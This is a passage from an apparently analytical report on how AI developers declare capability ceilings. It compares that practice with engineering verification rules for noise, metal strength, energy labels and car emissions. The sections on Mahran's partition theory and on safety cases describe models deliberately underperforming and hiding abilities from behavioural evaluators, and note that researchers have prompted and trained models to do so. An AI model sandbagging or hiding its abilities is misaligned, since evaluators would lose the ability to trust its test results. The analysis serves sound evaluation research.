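Some common statistical methods, such as the bootstrap, hide the problem. The bootstrap estimates uncertainty by drawing repeatedly from the observed results. When all 20 results are failures, every draw is a failure too, so the interval runs from zero to zero. *Exact Mixed-Locality Encodings for Resource-Constrained QAOA* (2026), a paper on quantum computing, warns of this and instead reports its zero successes in 30 trials with an upper limit of 9.5% on the success rate. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential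 Binary Models* (2026) similarly recommends that, after enough failures, testers say only that the success rate is below a chosen tolerance, not that it is zero.

The formula also assumes the attempts are independent. Suppose the 20 attempts were five tries at each of four tasks, and the model either always solves a given task or never does. The repeat tries add no information, so the real sample size is four. The upper limit on the share of such tasks the model can solve is then 53%, not 14%.

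Testers can run enough prompts to measure events that are not too rare. Kaur calculates what a clean result, meaning no harmful answers, would show about a model's rate of harmful answers on 520 harmful prompts, the size of a public test called AdvBench. It would favour a rate of 0.5% over 1% by almost 14 to 1, but a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result would not double the odds in favour of the lower rate if the higher one were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons risk is that rare, since nobody has measured the rates well. If one is, a larger set of prompts will not settle which rate is correct.

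### Errors that more attempts leave in place

The formula's only input is the number of failed attempts, so its result cannot account for mistakes in the prompt, the tools or the choice of task.

Suppose a model never solves a task when it has to answer straight away, but solves it 30% of the time when it can write and run code. A tester who makes 299 attempts without the code tool will put the success rate below 1%. That figure is correct for the setup tested, but a user who gives the model the tool will still succeed about 30% of the time.

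The missing 30 points are an elicitation gap. Such gaps can be large. Barnett and Thiergart cite a case in which new software around GPT-4 Turbo raised its success rate on one class of software flaws from 5% to 71%. They also describe a gap that a test of separate skills could miss. A model may fall just short on each skill that an attack needs, then get what it lacks from material in the user's prompt.

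Rewording a question can have a similar effect. Jo and Wilson describe a benchmark as two samples, one of questions and one of ways to phrase them. Its makers can collect as many questions as they like but usually phrase each one only one way. Repeating a question in the same words therefore does not show how the model would do with different wording.

The test tasks can also be a poor sample of real attacks. A model that gets 60% of the questions right in a standard set will probably do about as well on other questions from that set, but real attacks do not come from it. An engineer who tests a few bars of steel can at least try to sample from the steel that will go into the building, but someone testing for weapons risk usually has no such access to the attacks that matter. If the test tasks happen to be harder than a real attack, a ceiling based on them will be too low.

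*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* tells readers of a trial that reports no side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. Only the number of patients goes into the rule of three. Readers of a system card likewise need to know how thorough the elicitation was, how many attempts were made and for how long, and whether the tasks resemble the danger. Publishing a confidence interval alone can mislead them, because it gives an exact figure only for the error that is easiest to reduce, and they may assume it covers the others.

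### The partition theory

Barnett and Thiergart's explanation concerns the model under test. In the October preprint *What Lies Beyond Perception*, Mahran (2026) instead asks what any evaluator could certify by observing a model's behaviour.

The theory describes an agent, which may be a model, a person or a marking program, by which inputs it can tell apart. For example, a program that reads only the last line of a mathematical solution cannot distinguish sound reasoning from flawed reasoning that reaches the same number. It sorts solutions into groups by their final answer, and these groups are its partition. The theory's single axiom is that an agent's output depends on its input only through what the agent perceives, so if two inputs look the same to an agent, it must give both the same reply.

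A model that can tell apart everything the evaluator can, and more, can ignore the extra distinctions and reply exactly as a less perceptive model would, so the evaluator cannot tell the two models apart. But if the model confuses two inputs that the evaluator can distinguish, and no single reply is right for both, it will get at least one of them wrong, and an evaluator who tries both will catch the error. Passing every such test therefore shows that the model perceives at least as much as the evaluator does, but cannot show that it perceives no more, which is why Mahran calls the bound one-sided.

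Mahran illustrates this with 20 worked solutions. Each ends in a digit from 0 to 9, and its reasoning is either valid or flawed. The evaluator reads only the digit. One examinee reads both the digit and the reasoning, and another reads only the digit. If both always reply with a valid solution that ends in the right digit, the evaluator can't tell them apart. A third examinee misreads 8 as 3, and the evaluator catches the error.

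Adding an evaluator who reads the reasoning helps only if the more perceptive examinee is willing to show what it can do. If it keeps giving the same replies as the digit-only examinee, it also fails on the flawed solutions, and even the two evaluators together cannot tell whether it is hiding an ability or lacks it. Mahran concludes that a safety argument based only on behaviour must assume the model cooperates.

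Real evaluators do not meet all the conditions of the theory, but some of the differences make their task harder. To be certain of catching every confusion, an evaluator would have to try every input, which is impossible in practice. Also, when replies are random, a model that confuses two inputs has up to a one-in-four chance of passing on both by luck, although the evaluator can quickly reduce that chance by repeating the questions.

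Other departures help the evaluator. Mahran proves that a perfect disguise exists but does not show that a real model could work it out. To pass as a weaker model, a system would need to know how that model behaves, including its mistakes. An imperfect imitation may fail on some input, but the evaluator then learns only that the system differs from the weaker model, which could also be true of an honest system.

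The proof also assumes that the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay fixed and that the evaluator sees only the model's behaviour. A developer can retrain the model or examine its internal activity. Retraining can bring out a hidden ability. Examining the internals can reveal that a model draws a distinction, but failing to find one proves its absence only if the method loses no relevant information. Evaluators outside the company often lack the access for either.

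The theory is also limited because, as Mahran acknowledges, the ability to tell inputs apart is necessary for a task but not sufficient. A language model that can copy its prompt can distinguish all prompts, yet it may be unable to do anything useful with them. The theory therefore gives no reason to think that a particular model has hidden abilities, or that models often hide them. Its central result is close to common sense, since anyone who can do something can also decline to do it. It does correct the mistake of thinking that harder questions can replace evidence of cooperation. Mahran offers three predictions for others to test but reports no new experiments.

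### When a ceiling can be justified

A failed test is strong evidence that a model is harmless when a dangerous model would almost certainly have passed. Kaur gives the example of a test that a dangerous model would pass nine times in ten and a harmless one only once in ten. One failure shifts the odds towards "harmless" by a factor of nine, and three independent failures by a factor of 729. By contrast, a tester needs 149 failures in a row to rule out a success rate of 2%. A developer who wants to support a ceiling should therefore use tests that a dangerous model would easily pass.

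*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes an inability argument as a claim that a system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The developer identifies an ability that the harm requires, shows that the model lacks it even with strong elicitation, and concludes that the model cannot cause the harm. The developer should pick an ability that is much easier than carrying out the whole attack, because failing at a very difficult task proves little.

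*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out such an argument for cyberattacks. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. The paper's main example is a person with technical skills but no security expertise who uses the model to find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. The developer has to show that the model does not make this person as capable as a cybersecurity apprentice. The argument depends on five premises.

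| Premise | When it holds |
|---|---|
| The developer has identified the easiest routes to serious harm | The attacks resemble known ones, and outside experts have checked the list |
| A model that fails the proxy tasks would also fail to help with the real attack | The tasks are necessary steps in the attack, or reliably predict success at those steps |
| The cut-off score marks the point at which help becomes dangerous | Testers have measured how people at each skill level score without the model |
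| Testers got as much out of the model as an attacker could | Testers have tools, data and persistence at least equal to the attacker's |
| The model did not hold back | Testers have evidence of this beyond the low scores themselves |

The premise about routes to harm is most plausible for familiar attacks. Some methods are secret, so Goemans and colleagues suggest working with government security agencies. They do not claim that a developer can foresee new kinds of attack. For those, the template relies on monitoring after release and a plan to withdraw the model quickly, so even here the model's inability is only part of the argument. Monitoring might be too slow, a company has commercial reasons not to withdraw a product, and nobody can recall a model whose weights are public.

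For proxy tasks, Goemans and colleagues use capture-the-flag puzzles, in which the model must find a hidden string of text by exploiting a flaw. They warn that evaluators under commercial pressure may choose tasks the model does badly on. It is also hard to know which tasks are easy for an AI system, because its abilities are uneven. A model may fail at something any security trainee can do and still manage a later step that the trainee cannot. So it isn't enough for a proxy task to seem easier to people. The attack has to depend on that task, and the attacker must have no way around it, such as doing that step by hand. OpenAI's protein test for GPT-6 Astra rests on the same kind of assumption.

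Testing whether a model has reached the declared limit requires experiments on people, and volunteers may be less motivated than real attackers. Testers should also try more than one way of using the model. A beginner may simply talk to it, but a skilled programmer could build an automated agent around it that achieves more than the programmer or the model could alone.

For the most demanding cases, Goemans and colleagues ask testers to keep improving the prompts, tools and extra training until they see no more avoidable failures and further work brings little gain. A ceiling that concerns only unskilled attackers may need less of this work. Barnett and Thiergart also think testing could in principle rule out misuse, if evaluators were better than attackers at finding dangerous abilities. Evaluators can gain that advantage by working with versions of the model that have no safety training,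 and by training them further for the dangerous task. The advantage disappears if attackers obtain the weights, and it may not exist against a government with secret data and specialist staff.

The two papers therefore conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Barnett and Thiergart reject a ceiling on everything a model could ever do, while Goemans and colleagues defend a ceiling only on what certain people could get it to do. That weaker claim is enough for many decisions about misuse, provided the developer specifies which attackers it covers. It is not enough when the danger comes from the model acting on its own, because a model might use abilities that no human tester managed to draw out. The template leaves that danger for later work.

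For the reason Mahran gives, the hardest premise to support from test scores is that the model did not hold back. In 2024, Goemans and colleagues considered models of the time very unlikely to underperform deliberately, but researchers have since prompted and trained models to do it. Extra training on correct examples offers some protection, but less for abilities that people lack, because they have no correct examples to train the model on.

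A wide margin can make up for some weakness in elicitation. Goemans and colleagues use cautious cut-offs to allow for attackers' secret techniques and private data that testers cannot match. Their template gives no method for estimating how much these could raise a score, so the developer still has to decide how much margin is enough.

The template includes some premises without supporting evidence, such as the assumption that poor elicitation and deliberate underperformance are the only important ways a test could miss an ability. Goemans and colleagues call their work a proof of concept and say that it does not guarantee safety.

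Inability arguments work best for models that are far from dangerous, since those models fail at easy tasks. As models improve, they pass the easy tasks, and developers have to rely on harder ones. Even a dangerous model would fail these more often, so each failure is weaker evidence and testers need more attempts. A mistake at this stage would also do more harm.

The conclusion can also become outdated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a model's risks change with further training and new tools, and that a supplier may update a model without the knowledge of the firms that use it. An inability argument covers the version and tools the developer tested, so a significant change to either calls for new tests.

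## How other engineering fields set and verify declared values

Makers of saws, aircraft parts and refrigerators also publish limits for their products, and outsiders can often check those limits. A checkable declaration has four parts: a fixed test method, a stated uncertainty, a margin between the measured and declared values, and a rule for deciding when a later test refutes the declaration.

Declared noise is an upper bound, like a declared ceiling for an AI model, so it is harmful to declare too low a figure, whereas the declared strength of a metal is a lower bound, so it is harmful to declare too high a figure. Declaring a longer context window than a model can use well is harmful in the same way as overstating a metal's strength.

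### Noise from a single machine

The EU's Machinery Directive requires makers to publish how much noise their machines emit, though it sets no noise limits. Buyers can then choose quieter machines, and employers can assess the risk to their workers' hearing. National inspectors explain the duty in MD ADCO's *Guide for manufacturers on how to report noise emission in instruction manuals* (2015). If the sound level at the operator's position exceeds 70 decibels (dB), the maker must state it. If that level exceeds 80 dB, the maker must also state the sound power level, which measures all the sound the machine gives out. Both figures must include an uncertainty.

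The procedure for declaring and checking such figures is in ISO's *Acoustics — Declaration and verification of noise emission values of machinery and equipment* (1996), or ISO 4871 for short. ISO, the international standards body, confirmed it as current in April 2024. The definitions, which also appear in the Slovenian edition, SIST's *Acoustics* (2009), come down to one sum:

Ld = L + K

L is the level the maker measured, K is the uncertainty of that measurement, and Ld is an upper limit that repeated measurements are unlikely to exceed.

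Suppose a maker measures a saw's sound power level at 88 dB, with an uncertainty of 3 dB. It can declare the single number 91, or the two numbers 88 and 3. If an inspector later measures the saw at 90 dB, that confirms the declaration, even though 2 dB more means nearly 60% more sound power. A reading of 92 dB refutes it. *Advice for manufacturers*, from Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, likewise says that repeating the maker's test should give a result below the declared level plus its uncertainty.

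Rounding can change whether a reading confirms the declaration. If the maker had measured 88.4 dB with an uncertainty of 2.4 dB, the single declared number would be their sum, 90.8, rounded to 91. Declared separately, the two numbers round to 88 and 2, which add up to only 90. A reading of 90.6 dB would then confirm the single-number declaration but refute the two-number one.

An earlier draft of the standard offered only the single number. According to Higginson's *Noise Declarations*, many makers feared that adding up to 8 dB to their measurements would make their machines look much noisier than they were. Critics also pointed out that European law required a measured value rather than a statistical upper limit. As a compromise, the standard allows either the single number or two separate ones, but declarations under European law must use two, so buyers see both the measurement and the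 allowance.

A declared value can't be verified unless the maker and the inspector run the same test. A noise test code specifies how to mount and operate the machine and how to measure the sound. For the labelled values in an older series of standards, ISO (1985) requires the maker to use the same code as the inspector. HSE wants the data to represent the noisiest operation in typical use, so a maker can't test a saw with the blade spinning freely.

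A maker may use a cheaper, less accurate method to measure noise, but it must then add a larger margin, K, to the measured value. Jonasson (1992), in *Declaration and Verification of Noise Emission Values*, put K at about 3 dB for the more accurate methods and 7 dB for a simple survey. A saw measured at 88 dB would therefore be declared at 91 dB after a test by a more accurate method and at 95 dB after a survey. Higginson's later draft narrowed the difference, with K at 1.5 to 4 dB for the accurate methods and 4 to 6 dB for surveys.

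A declared ceiling creates the opposite incentive, because weak elicitation makes a model look safer. If AI developers followed the noise rule, the team with the weakest elicitation would have to add the most to its score.

The single-machine rule catches only declarations that are too low. An inspector who measured the saw at 75 dB would also confirm a declaration of 91 dB. Jonasson left this problem to the market, where a maker may lose sales by declaring a level so high that buyers think the machine is too noisy, and gets complaints from customers who try to verify a level that is too low. AI developers who declare capability ceilings mostly don't face pressure from complaints.

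### Noise from a batch

Manufacturers usually declare one value for a whole production series. Machines of the same design differ a little, so an inspector who happens to pick a quiet one could approve a noisy batch. ISO 4871 therefore sets stricter conditions for a batch. The rules below come from the draft that Higginson described in 1996, when it was out for its final vote, and are applied here to a declared upper limit of 91 dB.

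| Inspector's result | Decision about the batch |
|---|---|
| One machine at 88 dB or less | Declaration confirmed |
| One machine above 91.5 dB | Batch rejected |
| One machine between these values | Test two more machines |
| Average of the three at 89.5 dB or less | Declaration confirmed |

A reading of 90 dB would be enough to decide whether one saw complies, but not whether the batch does. The inspector can approve the batch on a single reading only if that reading is well below the limit.

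The statistics behind such rules are easiest to follow in Ecma International's *Declared Noise Emission Values of Information Technology and Telecommunications Equipment* (2025), an industry standard for computers and similar equipment. It separates two sources of variation. One is the spread between results when different laboratories measure the same unit, which Ecma puts at a standard deviation of 1.5 dB for most equipment. The other is the spread between units from the same production line. The total is the square root of the sum of their squares:

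σ = √(σ_R² + σ_P²)

Here σ_R is the spread between laboratories and σ_P the spread in production. Ecma uses a reference total of 2.0 dB, which corresponds to a production spread of about 1.32 dB.

The maker declares the average noise level of its sample and a second number to add to it. The sum is the declared upper limit, below which 93.5% of the units should lie. With a spread of 2.0 dB, the second number is 1.514 × 2.0, or 3 dB after rounding, so a computer with an average level of 60 dB has an upper limit of 63 dB.

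To check the limit, an inspector measures three units chosen at random and compares their average with

A = c − 1.514σ + 1.645σ/√n

where n is the number of units. The term −1.514σ moves down from the limit to where the average of a batch should be if exactly 6.5% of its units are too loud. The last term moves part of the way back up, because three units from an acceptable batch will sometimes come out louder than average. With σ = 2.0 and n = 3, the average has to be at least 1.1 dB below the limit. For the computer, that means 61.9 dB or less.

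A batch with 6.5% of its units above the limit passes this check 95% of the time, so the maker is well protected against an unlucky sample. Buyers have less protection against a bad batch. If half the units were above the limit, the average of three would still pass about one time in six, assuming independent readings and the same spread. With 12 units and the same formula, such a batch would pass less than once in a thousand checks. The rule should therefore state how many units to check.

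Ecma warns readers not to confuse the added number with an uncertainty. An uncertainty describes variation in both directions, while the addition only raises the declared limit. ISO 4871 uses K for both. AI developers would do better to state the two separately, because a reader who sees only the final figure can't tell whether the developer measured accurately or added a generous allowance.

### The strength of aircraft materials

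Aircraft designers use two declared values for an alloy's strength instead of the average, because roughly half of the material would be weaker than average. At least 99% of the material should be stronger than the A-basis value, and at least 90% should be stronger than the B-basis value, both with 95% confidence. US airworthiness rules require the 99% standard where the failure of a single part would make the structure lose its integrity, and allow the 90% standard where other parts would take over the load.

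The confidence is necessary because the engineer has tested only a sample. Suppose nobody knows how strength varies within the alloy, and call the strength that exactly 90% of the material exceeds t. A randomly chosen specimen is stronger than t with probability 0.9, so all n specimens are stronger than t with probability 0.9^n. If that happens, even the weakest specimen overstates the strength the engineer can count on. The engineer wants it to happen no more than 5% of the time:

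0.9^n ≤ 0.05

The probability that every specimen is stronger than the material's 10th percentile is 5.2% with 28 specimens and 4.7% with 29. The engineer can therefore break 29 specimens, the smallest number that brings this probability below 5%, and declare the strength of the weakest as the B-basis value. The A-basis value requires 0.99^n ≤ 0.05, which takes 299 specimens. The same formula gives an upper bound on a model's success rate when all of its attempts have failed.

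Fewer specimens are enough if the engineer assumes a distribution, such as the bell-shaped normal curve, and estimates its average and spread. This saves money but makes the result depend on the shape of the curve at its weak end, where a small sample has few specimens or none. Testing 299 specimens avoids that assumption, but the engineer must still assume that they are a random sample of the metal that will go into aircraft. If all 299 came from one good delivery, the A-basis value would describe only that delivery.

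AI benchmarks mostly report the equivalent of average strength. A buyer who depends on a model for every contract in an archive would learn more from a B-basis figure, such as an accuracy that the model exceeds on 90% of contracts of that kind. To produce one without assuming a distribution, a tester could draw 29 contracts at random, run the model many times on each to measure its accuracy, and report the lowest accuracy. This figure would usually be much lower than an average, which may be one reason developers don't advertise it.

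### Tolerances on EU energy labels

Two properly run tests of the same refrigerator seldom give exactly the same energy consumption. EU energy-label rules allow for this with verification tolerances, which set how far an authority's result may differ from the label before the label counts as wrong. Only authorities may use these tolerances, so manufacturers may not use them to improve the values they declare.

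Suppose a refrigerator uses 110 kWh a year in the maker's own test, and the tolerance is 10%. The maker should declare 110, and the authority will then accept any result up to 121. If the maker declares 100 instead, the authority will accept any result up to 110, so it will have to accept the label even if it also measures 110. The tolerance was supposed to protect the maker from an unlucky test, but here it lets the maker understate the refrigerator's electricity use by about 9%.

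Testing the refrigerator would never reveal this. The authority would have to compare the maker's own test records with the label, so it can enforce the rule only to the extent that it can get those records. If only some makers broke the rule, the honest makers' refrigerators would look worse by comparison in the shop.

When declaring noise, a saw's maker adds the uncertainty to its measurement, which makes the saw look louder. A refrigerator's maker would instead subtract it from measured energy use to make the appliance look more efficient. Publishing an uncertainty therefore does not guarantee that the declared value is cautious, because that depends on which side of the measurement the value is on.

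A developer could likewise use the variation between runs to declare a higher score than its system typically gets. Suppose it runs a benchmark five times, gets results between 70% and 74%, and publishes 74%. An outsider who gets 71% will probably attribute the difference to chance. The developer should publish the average and the spread, and evaluators should use the spread only to judge the outsider's result.

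### Guard bands

The tolerance on an energy label gives the maker the benefit of the doubt. ISO 14253-1, a standard for inspecting manufactured parts, instead counts measurement uncertainty against whichever party is using its own measurement to prove that a part meets or fails its specification.

Suppose a shaft must be no thicker than 50.00 mm, and the maker and the customer can each measure it to within 0.02 mm. The maker needs a reading of 49.98 mm or less to prove that the shaft conforms, and the customer needs a reading above 50.02 mm to reject it. The 0.02 mm strip on each side of the limit is called a guard band. If the reading is 50.01 mm, neither side has proved its case, and they need a better measurement or a contract rule for such cases.

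If the maker uses a wider guard band, fewer bad shafts reach customers, but the maker scraps more good ones. JCGM 106, a guide from the international organisations responsible for measurement, treats the width as a choice between these two risks. A wider band makes sense when a bad part could kill someone.

The noise rule for a single machine has no separate guard band for the inspector, because the maker's K should already cover differences between laboratories. A reading even slightly above the declared sum therefore refutes the declaration. Jonasson made an exception for inspectors who use a less accurate method than the maker. If the maker used an accurate method and the inspector uses a survey method, the reading may exceed the declared value by about 4 dB before it refutes the declaration.

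The condition for a declared ceiling, s + d < t, also uses a guard band, d, which is the developer's allowance for better elicitation. An outsider who wants to prove the ceiling wrong needs to allow only for errors such as remembered answers and faulty marking, because better elicitation could only raise the score further.

The two bands can therefore differ greatly in width. The developer's allowance may have to be very large, as GPT-4 Turbo's gain from extra software showed, while an outsider can often remove most doubts about a success by repeating it on fresh problems. Neither side has proved its case in the region between the two bands. OpenAI's phrase "cannot rule out" accurately describes a model in that region. The phrase "treated as High" reflects a decision about which side the uncertainty should count against, and for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI counted it against itself.

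### Which parts AI declarations have

AI declarations have parts of this structure, but seldom all of it. The three examples below are an operating rating, a declared score and a declared ceiling.

| Declaration | Test method | Uncertainty | Margin | Rule for refuting it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.2 has a context window of one million tokens | Clear for whether the model accepts the text, absent for how well it uses it | Not needed for acceptance | None | An input within the limit that the model rejects |
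| Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws | Fixed set of flaws, developer's own setup | Readers can calculate the part due to chance | None | None agreed |
| GPT-6 Astra stayed below OpenAI's Critical cut-offs in biology | Fixed tasks, elicitation chosen by OpenAI | No published estimate of d | The distance from each score to its cut-off | Cut-offs for single tests, but no rule for combining them |

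The context window comes closest to a complete declaration, because the developer claims only that the model accepts a text of a given length. Anyone can check this by sending a text that long. Buyers care about whether the model can work with a million tokens, and there is no standard test or pass mark for that.

Chance is the smaller problem for the 89.6% score. If the 1,829 flaws were a random sample of similar ones, the 95% interval would extend only about 1.4 percentage points in each direction. The noise standards would also require an estimate of how much the score changes when another laboratory repeats the test with its own staff and equipment. For computer noise, that figure is 1.5 dB, and every declaration includes it. An AI equivalent would require several laboratories to run the same model on the same benchmark under the same written instructions and publish the spread of their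 scores.

Ecma also requires a maker to describe the product configuration it tested. If the maker doesn't, the declared noise applies to every configuration of that product. Under such a rule, a developer that published a ceiling without naming the tools and token budget would be claiming that the model stays below it with any tools and any budget, so developers would soon start naming both. Anthropic's correction to the token budget in its Opus 4.8 system card would then have changed what the company was answerable for.

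### Does software have specimens and test conditions?

One objection to borrowing these methods is that software has no stable population to sample and no standard conditions in which to test it. A factory makes thousands of similar saws, and an inspector can test a few of them under conditions the industry has agreed on. But a model is one set of numbers, which its developer may replace next week and which customers use in many different ways.

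A tester doesn't need to buy three copies of a model, because exact copies have no production spread and σ_P should be close to zero. Results vary across repeated attempts, wordings and tasks, all of which the tester can sample. ISO 4871 also allows a declaration for a single machine, which needs no population, but Ecma dropped that option from its own standard because of statistical concerns. Engineers who agree on the general method therefore still disagree about how little data is enough.

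Updating a model is a reason to declare its limits again. In the noise standards, a batch consists of units built to the same technical specifications, and it can be part of a production series. A developer that changes a model has in effect started a new batch. But a hosted model can change without its customers knowing, whereas a saw changes only through wear after it leaves the factory. A declaration for software therefore has to name an exact version, and customers need a way to check which version they are using.

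Mature fields also have agreed test conditions less often than the objection assumes. HSE reviewed a small sample of European noise standards and found that results for the same type of machine might not be comparable, in some cases because the tester had to interpret a poorly defined method. Many of the standards needed changes. Noise engineers have had to write down, argue over and revise their test conditions, and AI evaluators can do the same.

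Developers can also borrow the rules for imperfect tests. A machine maker that can't follow a noise standard in full must list each exception in its technical report and may not claim full conformity. If it hasn't used an official standard, HSE requires it to describe its method and how the machine was running. If the declared level doesn't represent the noise in intended use, it must warn users. A developer could do all of this for a benchmark without waiting for an international committee.

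Speed is a harder problem because AI tests go out of date much faster than noise tests. The EU's 2015 guide still required makers of some outdoor machines to use the 1995 editions of two measurement standards, not the newer ones. This keeps old and new machines comparable, and a saw from 1995 makes noise in much the same way as a later one. OpenAI, by contrast, raised its virology cut-off within seven months and was already considering retiring the test. If a committee took five years to agree on an AI benchmark, most models would probably have reached the top score before it finished.

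For operating ratings and declared scores, the objection mainly shows that the work has yet to be done. The objection is much stronger against declared ceilings. Acoustic engineers know roughly what makes a saw loud, so they can specify a demanding operation and expect few surprises. Nobody has a comparable list of the prompts, tools and training that would bring out a model's full capability, or can draw a random sample of future attacks. Without such a sample, there is no equivalent of the 299 specimens, and d remains a judgement. Inspectors also assume that a product behaves the same way in the test as it does elsewhere, which is not always true even of machines.

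A developer could still supply the missing rule for refuting a declared ceiling. It could publish a set of tasks, a token budget and a list of permitted tools, and state that the ceiling is refuted if any outside group reaches the cut-off within those conditions on problems the model has not seen. The rule would not prove the ceiling correct, since an attacker could go beyond the conditions, but it would stop the developer from explaining away a failed check.

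The declaration should also state what happens if a check refutes it. ISO's older standards don't specify this, and inspectors get their power from the law. Higginson notes that a customer or a rival manufacturer can complain about a false noise figure, and that the authority can order the machines off the market if it finds fraud. A developer could commit in advance that, if a check refutes its declared ceiling, it will apply the safeguards its own framework requires above the threshold and keep them in place while it investigates.

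## How declared and in-service performance differed in cars and disk drives

European cars have burned more fuel on the road than their official figures, some Volkswagen diesels emitted far more pollution than the law allowed, and disk drives have needed replacing more often than their declared failure rates implied. The cars had all passed their official tests. These errors made the products look better than they were. The same happens when an AI developer advertises a context window that its model uses badly or declares a capability ceiling that is too low.

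### Fuel consumption on European roads

A carmaker needs official approval to sell a new model in the EU, and the process includes a laboratory test of carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions. The car runs on rollers while a driver follows a set pattern of speeds. The result also gives the official fuel consumption, since nearly all the carbon in the fuel turns into CO2. In 2009 the EU began limiting the average official CO2 figure of each manufacturer's new cars, with penalties for exceeding the limit.

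The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research non-profit, began comparing these figures with emissions on the road in 2012. It expresses the gap as a share of the official value:

gap = (road emissions − official emissions) / official emissions

*From Laboratory to Road* (Tietge, Díaz and colleagues, 2019) found that the gap between declared and actual fuel consumption grew from about 8% for new cars in 2001 to 39% in 2017. The data covered about 1.3 million cars in eight countries and came from drivers' fuel logs, company fleets, fuel cards and magazine tests. Drivers who log their fuel may not be typical, so the exact size of the gap is uncertain, but it grew in all the samples.

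The average official figure fell 30% over those years, from 170 to 119 grams per kilometre. Adding the gap back gives roughly 184 and 165 grams, a fall of only 10%. Nearly two-thirds of the declared improvement therefore did not occur on the road. By 2017, the average driver was paying about €400 a year more for fuel than the official figures implied.

ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2014) pointed out that the test used at the time, the New European Driving Cycle (NEDC), was not designed to measure average fuel consumption. The rules allowed manufacturers choices that lowered the result, and manufacturers appeared to use them. For example, a laboratory could start the test with a fully charged battery, so the engine didn't have to charge it. The gap between declared and in-service consumption also rose sharply when a manufacturer redesigned a model. Drivers don't suddenly change their habits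 when a new model comes out, so these jumps point to the cars and how manufacturers tested them.

ICCT's *From Laboratory to Road* (2015) attributed more than half of the gap to the ways manufacturers optimised the laboratory test, and about a tenth to technologies such as stop-start systems, whose effect differs between the test cycle and everyday driving.

In 2017 the EU began replacing the NEDC with a more realistic test, the Worldwide Harmonised Light Vehicles Test Procedure (WLTP). Among cars from 2018, ICCT (2024) found a gap between declared and in-service figures of 32.7% for those tested under the NEDC and 7.7% for those tested under the WLTP. The WLTP gap grew to 14.1% for cars from 2022.

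### Meters in every new car

Most of these road figures came from volunteers and company fleets. Since 2021, new cars with a combustion engine have had to carry a device that records their fuel use and distance travelled. The first official analysis of these records, the European Commission's *Commission report under Article 12(3) of Regulation (EU) 2019/631* (2024), covered 617,194 cars registered in 2021. The gap was 23.7% for petrol cars, 18.1% for diesels and 21.2% for the two together.

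The Commission had expected a gap of about 16%. Road emissions had been about 40% above the NEDC figures, and the new test's figures are about 21% above them, so the remaining gap should be 1.40/1.21 − 1. The sample may explain some of the difference, because its petrol and diesel cars were about 7% heavier than the average new car, and heavy cars tend to have larger gaps.

Díaz, Tietge and Dornoff (2026), in *On the way to ‘real-world’ CO2 values*, used records from nearly 8 million cars, weighted to match sales, and estimated the gap between declared and real-world values at 18% for 2021 and 19% for 2023. Fuel logs from a German website gave a gap of only 11–12% over the same period, probably because they come mostly from private drivers and leave out company cars. Measurements from real use can therefore mislead too, if the users sampled are not typical of drivers overall.

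It is also unclear how steadily the gap has grown under the new test. TNO (2025), a Dutch research institute, analysed Dutch fuel-card records and found that the gap shrank until 2022 and has grown since. The carmakers' association, ACEA, has said there is too little data from on-board meters to establish a trend, according to e-mc2.gr's *Car emissions 14% higher than advertised by manufacturers, study finds*.

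ACEA also argues that the main purpose of a laboratory test is to let customers compare cars. But customers can reliably rank cars by their official figures only if the gap between official and in-service performance is similar for all of them. In the Commission's first data, the gap for petrol cars ranged from 10% to 32% across manufacturers, enough to put two similar cars in the wrong order.

### Plug-in hybrids

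Plug-in hybrids have a much larger gap, and most of it comes from an assumption about their owners. These cars can run on a battery or an engine, so their official figure is a weighted average:

C = U × C_b + (1 − U) × C_e

Here C_b is what the car emits while drawing on its battery, and C_e is what it emits once the battery has run down. U, the utility factor, is the share of distance that regulators assume people drive in battery mode. A car with a longer electric range gets a higher U.

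Suppose a car emits nothing on its battery and 150 grams per kilometre on its engine. If U, the assumed share of distance driven on the battery, is 80%, the official figure is 30 grams per kilometre. If owners actually drive 20% of the distance on the battery, the car emits 120 grams per kilometre, four times as much. Techno-Science's *Plug-in hybrids*, a report on an ICCT study, puts the assumed share at about 80% and the measured share at about 20%.

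Díaz and colleagues found that the gap for plug-in hybrids grew quickly while the gap for other cars barely changed:

| Year of registration | Gap, petrol and diesel cars | Gap, plug-in hybrids |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 18% | 265% |
| 2022 | 18% | 323% |
| 2023 | 19% | 401% |

Plug-in hybrids gained electric range over these years, which raised U and lowered their official figures. But the share of driving done on electricity fell, according to Techno-Science. A manufacturer could therefore lower its official average by fitting bigger batteries, even if drivers didn't charge them.

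The European Environment Agency (2026) published the newest data on 3 September. They extend to cars registered in 2024 and, after cleaning, cover 9,033,892 cars. The campaign group Transport & Environment (T&E) analysed 220,000 plug-in hybrids from this dataset. T&E's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times, on average, what official tests claim* reports that those registered in 2024 emitted an average of 145 grams per kilometre on the road, compared with an official figure of 24 grams. Conventional cars averaged 169 grams, so plug-in hybrids emitted only 14% less. T&E campaigns against plug-in hybrids, but the measurements come from the manufacturers and national authorities.

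The EU lowered the utility factor in 2025 and plans to lower it again in 2027. In September 2026, carmakers were lobbying to cancel the 2027 reduction, according to The Next Web's *Plug-in hybrids emit six times their official rating*.

T&E's *Still smoking* found that, in upgraded models, longer electric range offset three-quarters of the rise in official emissions that the first correction had caused. T&E takes this as evidence that the correction leads to better cars. It may, but a longer range also raises U, so official emissions could fall again without a matching fall in emissions on the road.

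The official figures have also made the EU's climate policy look more effective than it was. Díaz and colleagues estimate that official emissions from new cars with an engine fell by 16% between 2018 and 2023, while their emissions on the road fell by 1%.

### Volkswagen's diesels

Diesel engines also emit nitrogen oxides (NOx), which damage the lungs. In 2012 the ICCT looked for a laboratory to measure what diesel cars sold in the United States emitted on the road. It chose West Virginia University, which received about $69,387 for the work, according to Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

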